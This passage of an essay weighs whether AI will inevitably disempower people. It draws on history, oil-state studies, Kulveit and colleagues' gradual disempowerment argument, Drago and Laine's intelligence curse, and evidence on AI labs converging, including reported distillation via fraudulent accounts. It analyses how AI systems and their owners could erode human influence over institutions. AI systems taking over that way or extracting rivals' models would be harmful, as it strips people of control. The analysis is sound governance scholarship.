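They also argue that power affects which machines engineers build. American taxes, for example, fall more heavily on wages than on equipment, so a firm may replace a cashier with a self-service till even if the till is barely more productive. With different taxes or stronger unions, more research might go into tools that let nurses or electricians do work they could not do before.

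Barnett and colleagues would answer that such tools are a passing phase. Acemoglu and Johnson's history cannot refute this, because none of the machines in it could do all of a worker's job. But it does show that, over several centuries, the same kinds of machines left workers much better off under some institutions than under others.

### Why adoption takes longer than invention

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies have more time to adapt than many forecasts imply. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through the economy as separate steps. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work.

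Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence. They think many jobs will shift towards supervising AI, and they reject technological determinism.

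AI systems have since become far more capable than those of early 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expected unreliability to slow adoption, but it is now a smaller obstacle, most of all in programming, where users can test the results immediately and don't need a regulator's permission. This weakens their forecast of how fast adoption would happen more than their explanation of what determines that speed. A hospital, for example, still has to settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis, however good the software is.

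A bigger difficulty is that slow adoption can have the same result as fast adoption. If a ministry takes forty years instead of five to hand its decisions to software, claimants have longer to object, but they may still lose. The delay helps only if people use it. Jedlička thinks they will, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect such systems to arrive.

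### Doors, chariots and printing

Roland's *War and Technology* (2009) takes its image of technology as an open door from the medieval historian Lynn White. White suggested that the stirrup helped bring about feudalism in eighth-century Europe. It let an armoured rider put his weight behind a lance, and the Frankish ruler Charles Martel seized church land to support a class of such riders. Critics accused White of determinism, but he had called the stirrup only a catalyst, which would have had different effects under different social conditions.

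Roland's own examples also support the other side. From the eighteenth century BCE, he writes, states between Egypt and Mesopotamia either adopted the war chariot "or ceased to compete". A king could refuse the chariot only if he was willing to lose. The chariot's dominance was not permanent, but it lasted some five centuries, until around 1200 BCE.

Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, also warns that those who develop a technology and those who adopt it can form a self-sustaining system, as weapons makers and armed forces did in the Cold War. The system may eventually lead them to an outcome that serves none of their interests, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI. Roland concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Outcomes that people choose can still be robust, however.

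Movable type is a popular example of a technology whose effects depended on the society around it. Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg, yet type transformed Europe and not China. The usual explanation is that a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters and a European one only a small set of letters. If that is the whole explanation, the example counts against the view that institutions decide a technology's effects, because the number of characters is a technical constraint that mattered without any choice by a ruler or guild.

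The historian Tsien Tsuen-hsuin explains in his 1985 volume on Chinese paper and printing that Chinese printers already had a cheap method, carving each page into a wooden block. They could store the blocks and print a few more copies whenever customers wanted them. China could therefore reproduce texts in quantity long before Europe could, using a different method.

The larger contrast is in printing's effects. Tsien argued that it encouraged religious revolt and new national literatures in Europe, while in China it helped preserve a shared written language and classical learning. This is better evidence for the institutional view than the story about type, but China and Europe differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the contrast came from their institutions.

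### If institutions compete as well

The main objection to this view is that competition selects institutions just as it selects machines. In his own argument about growth, MacAskill told Patel that a culture devoted to automating textile production would come to dominate the world economy. But such a culture also has its own property laws, banks and attitudes to work, and if growth spreads its looms, it may spread those too.

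The best reply is that competition removes only the arrangements that fall too far behind, so several may survive. Suppose the most competitive arrangement scores 100 and four others score 98, 96, 80 and 60. If a society can survive while trailing by up to five points, three arrangements remain, and competition does not determine which of them a society has. One might leave most people without a say, while another gives everyone a vote and a share of the income. If a society can trail by only one point, a single arrangement survives. Democracies and dictatorships have both run industrial economies, which suggests that more than one arrangement has been able to survive, but AI could change how many can.

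Acemoglu and Johnson's argument implies that the scores can change too. If institutions influence which machines engineers build, an arrangement may be inefficient today partly because few people have designed tools for it. A country that had spent twenty years developing AI to support human caseworkers would lose less efficiency by keeping them than a country that had only bought software to replace them.

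Competition can also spread a rule that a country adopted for other reasons. After 1815 Britain was the strongest power in the world, and it pressed Portugal, France and the Netherlands to end their slave trades. Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception, since enslaved people there won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s, but British pressure mattered in much of the world. Britain had outcompeted its rivals through its industry and navy, and other countries then had to deal with its antislavery policy as well. If AI gives one or two countries a similar lead, their domestic politics could set rules for people who can't vote there.

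## The view that the choice lasts only while people are needed

In the late nineteenth century, British mill hands who wanted higher wages could strike, and a mill on strike earned its owner nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson give this kind of bargaining power much of the credit for workers' eventual gains from machines. A third view accepts their history but holds that ordinary people can influence institutions only as long as employers and governments need their work. On this view, people have to settle how society uses, owns and governs AI before it can replace them.

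### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of this view. AI researchers usually call a system "aligned" if it does what its designers want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies, and call an economy, a state or a culture aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. These systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
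2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying.
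6. If they drift far enough, people lose their influence for good, and in the worst case can no longer secure what they need to live.

People exert explicit influence when they set out to change something, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They exert implicit influence without trying. A café, for example, stays open because thousands of people have wages to spend and buy coffee on their way to work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Dictators are also subject to implicit influence, because they need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders.

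A similar limit applies to harmful ideas. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to run out of them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, an ideology could outlast the people it harms.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more than explicit influence, and that people underrate it because every society so far has had it. This also means that nobody has seen how well voting works without it.

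### From lost wages to lost power

Suppose AI takes over most of the work in a country. Wages shrink, and the income goes to whoever owns the AI systems. The government, which used to get most of its revenue from taxes on workers, now gets it from taxes on AI profits.

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion depends on people's work. If people can withhold a quarter of that £80 billion by striking, emigrating or evading tax, they can cost the government £20 billion, so granting a demand that costs £10 billion is cheaper than refusing it. After automation, the government raises £300 billion, but only £10 billion depends on people's work. Withholding a quarter of that would cost it only £2.5 billion, so refusing the same demand would leave it £7.5 billion better off. The government could afford the demand more easily than before, since it would take about 3% of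 revenue instead of 10%, but it would no longer have a financial reason to agree.

Voters could still remove a government that refused. However, an election result takes effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on it. A president who ignores a defeat needs thousands of them to go along with him, and many may not. If AI systems do this work, he needs far fewer people. Explicit influence therefore depends partly on implicit influence. Elections could also continue but lose their meaning if ministers relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant.

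One remedy for lost wages is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes the state responsible for supporting people. The government would become its citizens' main source of money, instead of depending on them for it, and could threaten to stop paying. People would then have to rely on their control of the state to protect their livelihoods, just as that control was weakening.

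### Why the choice could close

A parliament today could give every citizen a share in the companies that own AI. Thirty years from now, the same parliament might get nearly all its revenue from those companies and use their software to write its laws. It would still have the legal power to pass the measure, but the companies would have far more ways to stop it. In practice, parliament would have lost the choice, even if AI's capabilities had not changed.

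Suppose, in another invented example, that people living under a bad arrangement have a 10% chance of overturning it each year. Their chance of succeeding within twenty years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if their bargaining power declines so quickly that the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves every year, their chance of ever succeeding is only about 19%. Their loss of bargaining power would then probably lock in the arrangement. People who expect to correct mistakes later are assuming that their chances will hold steady.

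Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between firms or states to speed up the process. But the argument about bargaining power would apply even to a country with no rivals, because its rulers would still need their citizens less.

People may also get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. If the model is right, people would have the most power to protest while wages were rising, when they had the least reason to.

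### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes much the same argument using oil states as a model. A rentier state gets much of its income from rents, such as payments for oil, instead of from taxing what its people produce. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and less democracy than one would expect from their wealth.

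Drago and Laine think modern states build schools and run honest courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax. A ruler with an oil field gets no such return, and needs to invest only enough to get the oil to port. They expect AI to give every government and large company a similar source of income. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for schools.

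Drago and Laine also expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and people are needed to manage it. AI will keep improving, and with robotics it could replace people in the army and the civil service as well as in the economy. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If company taxes approached such levels elsewhere, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

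They don't think the outcome is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and governments to strengthen democratic institutions first. In an earlier essay, Drago wrote that voters in healthy democracies could defeat the curse through elections. But he expected societies to have only one to five years to act once AI that outperformed people at most economic activity was widely available. He did not explain how he reached those numbers, and the case for acting early does not depend on them.

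### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

The argument depends on the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. Slavery shows that being needed is not enough, because people have bargaining power only if they can refuse. Caribbean planters depended entirely on their slaves and still treated them with great brutality, because slaves could not withhold their work without risking their lives.

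A government may also respond to needing people by controlling them instead of serving them. Kulveit and colleagues give public schooling as an example of what states provided because they relied on their citizens. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose 2022 study they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

Institutions also sometimes serve people they don't need. Most pensioners no longer work, but democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. A defender of the argument would answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and who would object if it abandoned their parents. So far, every country has needed at least some of its people to work.

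The Gulf states are an even harder case for this view. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they have few rights and can lose permission to stay. Citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive secure government jobs and generous benefits. Being needed has not made the foreigners better off than the citizens. But the citizens also have little say over their rulers, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

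Drago and Laine find some support for the premise in the history of weapons, drawing on work by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and inequality fell. But this is at most a tendency, since Assyria equipped large armies with iron and remained an absolute monarchy.

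### What oil did to democracy

Oil states offer a better test because there are dozens of them. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared that score with the country's oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, earlier democracy and several other factors. It estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points.

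Exports of minerals such as copper had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the premise well, because farming employs many people and usually brings the government little money directly, while a mine or an oil field employs few and can bring it a great deal.

Ross also estimated what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered oil worth $10 billion a year. The country would lose 0.93 points over five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

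Ross's method could not rule out that oil countries were undemocratic for other lasting reasons, such as their colonial history. Researchers often address this with fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) studied this problem with data going back to 1800. In their main analysis, which covered 163 countries up to 2006 and used fixed effects, they found no sign that oil reduced democracy. They also looked at 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of these countries. It rose in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

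In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the two centuries provided little relevant evidence, because no country produced much oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Even then, a few foreign companies took most of the profit in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

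The effect on democracy appears after that change. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross also explain why Haber and Menaldo's evidence from 53 countries was misleading. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster, and a study that looks only at oil states misses that difference.

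The effect is still modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that a rise of about $2,600 in yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one to five points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the effect began. They say they cannot prove that the seizure of oil profits caused the change. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that scholars have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern.

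If Andersen and Ross are right, though, their result suggests that capabilities alone don't fix arrangements. Oil could do the same things in 1985 as in 1965, but the income from it went to different owners, and its effect on politics changed as well. The new owners were governments that claimed to act for their people, but public ownership gave people little protection where they did not already control the state.

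### Norway and the order of events

When Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a competent civil service, little corruption and a press that scrutinized the government. Norway saved much of the oil income in a public fund, which was worth over $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, doubts that countries without such institutions could easily copy what Norway did.

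When oil comes first, results can still differ widely, as they did in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

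Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt. If so, Omanis did well because their ruler had reason to fear them, even though he didn't need their taxes. But they got better hospitals without gaining much power over the government. Drago and Laine add that such a ruler could withdraw the benefits once the threat of revolt had passed, and that AI surveillance and armed drones might remove that threat altogether.

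Broader studies also suggest that existing institutions matter. For *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik studied economic growth in 87 countries. Natural resources slowed growth where institutions let powerful people seize the income, but did less harm where institutions were better and none in the 15 countries with the best institutions. In *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (2009), Torvik argues that this variation is more interesting than the average effect, since Norway and Botswana prospered while Nigeria and Venezuela did not. These results concern growth, but an economy can grow while most people lose influence.

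Princeton University describes a model in which the starting point has lasting effects. A region rich in resources ends up either with a varied economy and strong institutions or with neither. The first outcome is much more likely if its people had skills and social ties before extraction began. A fall in commodity prices can still push a successful region into the second outcome, and the region may not recover when conditions improve.

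Most rich democracies built their institutions before AI, as Norway did before oil. Andersen and Ross cite other studies finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Judging by oil alone, one would expect AI income to entrench today's autocracies but not to destroy today's democracies. This is considerably more hopeful than what Drago and Laine expect.

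### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Even the richest oil state needs soldiers, officials, doctors and cleaners. About 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and much of that depends on people's work. Norway's democracy has survived a large income that its people did not earn, but this is not evidence that a democracy can survive when the state hardly needs its people.

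The statistics on oil states have the same limit. If democracy weakens steadily as states need people less, the oil results understate what AI could do. Democracy might instead hold up well until the army and police no longer need people, then fail suddenly. No oil state has come close enough to that point for us to know which is more likely.

Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. A ruler can seize an oil field with a few thousand troops, but several companies in several countries may offer similar AI systems, and people can run some of them on their own computers. Citizens could also use AI to organise or to check what officials tell them. When Drago and Laine posted *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, an internet forum, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for anyone to credit Norway's success to its institutions. The objection is fair,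 but it applies less to studies that compare dozens of countries.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that feedback in these scenarios only reinforces the danger. He bases this objection on a long history of organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He imagines a political struggle between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost theirs to it.

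He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as "global and permanent" as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Proponents of this view discuss resistance but argue that automation would weaken it. Unions lose leverage when employers can replace their members. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and winning over the public. AI could also help a state predict unrest and stop it early, using machines that do not refuse orders.

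Jedlička's examples partly support this reply. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking machines punishable by death. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios could not make their shows without them. These cases are good evidence that people will resist, but they come from societies that still needed human work, so they can't show that resistance would succeed in a society that didn't.

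On the other hand, Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI-equipped security forces would defeat an uprising, without examining how such a conflict might go or whether governments would trust machines with the task. Jedlička is also right that people can act on what they expect. If enough of them believe the argument, they may use their bargaining power while they have it and prevent their disempowerment. He does not promise this. He accepts that disempowerment could proceed quietly for a long time before any revolt, and that a government that crushed a revolt might end up stronger.

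### The search for a good outcome

If people lose their bargaining power, something else would have to protect their interests. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, looked for such protections at a 2025 workshop on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Speakers proposed new democratic institutions and AI delegates to represent citizens, and disagreed about whether competition forces states to treat their people badly. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that the best plan he knew of was to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", and concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests still count after AGI arrives.

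Property rights may be a weak protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to industrialists. They lost it slowly, though, and most stayed rich. People who owned shares in AI companies might likewise live comfortably while their influence declined, but people who owned nothing would lack even that protection.

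Duvenaud's judgement is discouraging, but it shows only that a small group of researchers had not found an answer. He described the field's thinking as undeveloped and wished the speakers had offered more precise hypotheses. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers planned to ask at a third meeting, in Berkeley in May 2026, whether any stable society could preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed to speak there on "A typical, reasonably-good future".

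## Whether the same capabilities would arise anyway

All three views assume that AI that can do most human work is coming, whoever builds it. The main evidence for this is the history of inventions and how quickly AI companies now catch up with one another.

### What simultaneous inventions show

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium cheaply. Aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000°C, but it dissolves in molten cryolite, another mineral, at about half that temperature, and an electric current then separates out the metal. Barnett and colleagues argue from such cases that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made by only one person needed explaining.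 Merton suspected that many of these would have had a second discoverer if rivals had not stopped work when they heard of the first.

Hall and Héroult arrived at the same design, probably because few others were chemically workable. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937, and their engines used the same principle but had different designs. The Aztecs and the Spanish had similar institutions, and many of their technologies served similar functions. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on a grid, wove cotton and used money, though the Aztecs often paid in cacao beans and the Spanish in silver.

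The Aztec case is the best evidence of what would happen if history ran again, because Aztec and Spanish societies had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Hall and Héroult, by contrast, could both draw on decades of published European chemistry and on the dynamo, which had recently made electricity cheap. But the Aztec case is also the loosest match, since the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and cities had appeared in Mesopotamia some 3,000 years before they appeared in Mexico. Independent inventors produced roughly similar things, sometimes millennia apart, while those who produced nearly the same thing in the same year had usually started from the same knowledge.

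Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out whatever nobody invented. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree, with 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one at random. On average, about 264 apples have two or more men reaching for them, 368 have one, and 368 have none. Simultaneous discovery would look common, even though more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. If an average of m men reach for each apple, the share they miss is e⁻ᵐ, so with five men per apple they miss fewer than 1%.

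So many people now work on AI that they seem unlikely to miss an important capability for long, provided they search independently. If thousands of researchers all try the same approach, they will leave most of the alternatives unexplored.

### How finely to describe an outcome

In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly cites two historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Kelly admits that only a rerun of history could prove that an invention was inevitable, and he takes inevitability to mean that the "same abstracted inventions" would arise again. Whether they would depends on how abstractly an invention is described, since nearly every society finds some way to light a room after dark, but no two would produce bulbs identical in every detail.

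The jet engine shows that whether the same capability would arise anyway depends on how specifically we describe it. If the capability is an aircraft that flies without a propeller, three countries developed it within a few years: Germany in 1939, Italy in 1940 and Britain in 1941. If a turbine in the hot exhaust must also drive the compressor at the front, only Germany and Britain match, because the Italian aircraft used an ordinary piston engine to compress the air. If the fuel and turbine design must also be the same, no two countries match. Von Ohain's first engine in Germany burned hydrogen and its turbine took in gas from the rim, while Whittle's in Britain burned liquid fuel and gas flowed through its turbine along the shaft.

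The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical Contingency* (1997), treats necessity as a matter of degree. An outcome is more necessary the less it depends on what came before, and that dependence can vary with how we describe the outcome. The question being asked therefore has to determine how detailed the description is, and neither side should choose the level of detail after looking at the cases.

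Structural disempowerment depends on what AI can do in broad terms. If machines can do most paid work more cheaply than people, the kind of neural network they use makes little difference to those people. But some technical details do affect who has power. Of two systems that do the same work equally well, one might run on a laptop and the other might need a data centre. A single company could control access to the second much more easily. Overseers might also be able to follow the reasoning of one system but not the other. These details could still vary even if different paths of AI development led to the same capabilities.

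### Replaying the tape

In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rewound and run again, it would turn out very differently. The philosopher John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), found two ideas in this. One is that identical starting points can lead to different results by chance, for example through a lucky experiment in an AI laboratory. The other is that a result may depend on a particular earlier event. Today's investment in AI, for example, might depend on OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT in 2022.

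Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, applies Gould's experiment to technology. He thinks inventors explore only a small and haphazard part of what is possible, and that an option with an early lead attracts more work, which extends its lead. But he also thinks people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes, and that inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that the timing, order and details of technologies could turn out quite differently, but that the major kinds would probably appear eventually.

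Kim Sterelny's *Contingency and History* (2016) helps explain why accidents might affect when an AI capability arises more than whether it does. He argues that accidents matter more where a few people command many others. When thousands of people decide separately, their quirks tend to cancel out, but nothing cancels out a ruler's. AI involves both kinds of decision. Thousands of researchers look for better methods, so someone will probably find any method within reach, but a handful of executives and officials decide whether to spend tens of billions of dollars on trying it.

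### What AI developers share

Biologists face a similar problem when they use convergence as evidence. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell warns that two lineages may evolve the same feature partly because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Vertebrates and cephalopods, for example, both start building their eyes with versions of a gene called Pax6, which they inherited from a common ancestor.

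People and octopuses evolved similar eyes separately, but AI developers share designs, suppliers and staff. Nearly all leading language models are based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that developers use. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between companies for large sums. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and, after the researcher refused, reportedly raised the offer to $1.5 billion.

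Even the chips used for AI are partly an accident. Nvidia designed its graphics processors for video games, and researchers later found that they suited neural networks. The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it fits the machines that happen to exist. If every company builds on the same winning idea, we can't tell from their agreement whether other ideas would have won in a different history.

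Some developers may also learn from their rivals' models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic said that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time that independent development would take. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba.

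Moonshot has attracted the most attention because it makes the leading model that anyone can download. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes an American official's allegation that the company distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Two months later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The accusers are competitors and a government that sees China as a rival. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Moonshot could have both innovated and copied. But even if it copied nothing, it did not develop its models in isolation from American ones.

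### How quickly followers catch up

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Several earlier open-weight releases had similar delays, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

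The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the capability measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. For cybersecurity, it found a gap of six to seven months in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

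An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Some developers may be tuning their models to tests they can see, which would produce this difference. Raschka adds that companies may reach a score well before they release a model, so the true gap is probably longer than his figures.

Even with a gap of ten months, a company that withholds a capability can't expect to keep it from the world for long. But we can't infer from the gap how long the followers would have taken without a leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gains 12 points of capability a year. A follower would gain only 6 on its own, but by learning from the leader it stays three months behind. After four years the leader has 48 points and the follower has 45. Without the leader, the follower would have only 24 points and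 would need another four years to reach 48, even though the gap between them was only three months.

Rivals can learn from a successful model which approach works without copying anything, and investors become more willing to fund that approach. Drago argues that people chose to bring AI forward before it made economic sense. Google published the transformer when it could have kept it secret, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If they are right, nobody could have trained such a model much sooner than OpenAI did, but this does not show that anyone else would have trained one within two years.

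The leading closed models are better evidence that no single company is essential. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's scored 166. If any one of these companies had shut down that month, the other two would still have had models within three points of its best. The companies share many inputs, but those inputs would have remained available to the other two.

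The case for convergence therefore depends on when the imagined history branches off from ours. If it branches off in 1950, there might be no video game sales to fund the chips and no published transformer, and nobody knows how long AI would have taken. The case is much stronger if the branch happens today, because many organisations already have the methods, the staff and at least some of the chips. This later branch is also the one that matters for decisions people can still make.

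Even then, AI development would remain vulnerable to a long American slowdown, which would affect far more of the world's computing supply than the failure of any one company. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

### Wheels, reactors and clones

Drago's reply to Barnett and colleagues relies on examples of technologies that people could have used but didn't. The Aztecs made toys with wheels but carried goods on their backs. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of harnessing them to carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of horses and oxen, but Drago points out that a person can push a wheelbarrow and that llamas can pull a cart.

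Barnett and colleagues count the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. The principle did appear independently, but nobody in the Americas developed it into a vehicle. The absence of wheeled vehicles there is a good counterexample to the idea that useful inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. It is a weaker example of people choosing their technology, because an invention can be absent when no one has thought of it or seen its value. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages, though nobody had decided against wheelbarrows.

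Drago also mentions Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make, and a Greek device from the second century BCE for predicting the movements of the heavens. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century CE. Such losses are less likely now that thousands of people hold copies of the same knowledge.

Some people object that ancient societies tell us little about modern technology. In his later work, Heilbroner argued that technical change followed a more regular path once capitalism guided it. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, replies in *No True Scotland* that historians disagree about what made the Industrial Revolution possible, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier societies were heading towards it. He also warns against circular definitions. If only societies with certain technologies count as civilisations, every civilisation will have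 converged on them.

Nuclear power and human cloning are more recent tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power has close substitutes. This fits the United States Navy's decision to keep using reactors in submarines, because no other engine lets a submarine stay under water for months. The example also concerns deployment more than capability, since American engineers never forgot how to build reactors.

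Human cloning is closer to a capability that people declined to develop. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the benefits of cloning are slow, which is reasonable because even a perfect copy of a great scientist would start life as a baby. Breeders do clone cattle and horses, which pay off sooner. Cloning shows that moral objections can hold back a technology for a generation when its benefits are slow. AI that does paid work can earn money within days, so cloning is weak evidence that moral objections would hold it back.

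Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed restraint are also limited, because both involve technology that already existed. Smugglers took the designs of British industrial machines abroad despite an export ban, and American attempts to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years. Stopping people from copying an invention is harder than stopping them from developing it, especially if the first attempt costs billions.

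### Making another technology competitive

Drago's most useful example is renewable energy. It once cost much more than energy from fossil fuels, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers gained experience and the price fell until it could compete. For solar panels, each doubling of total production has lowered costs by roughly 20%. After n doublings, the cost is therefore:

cost = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

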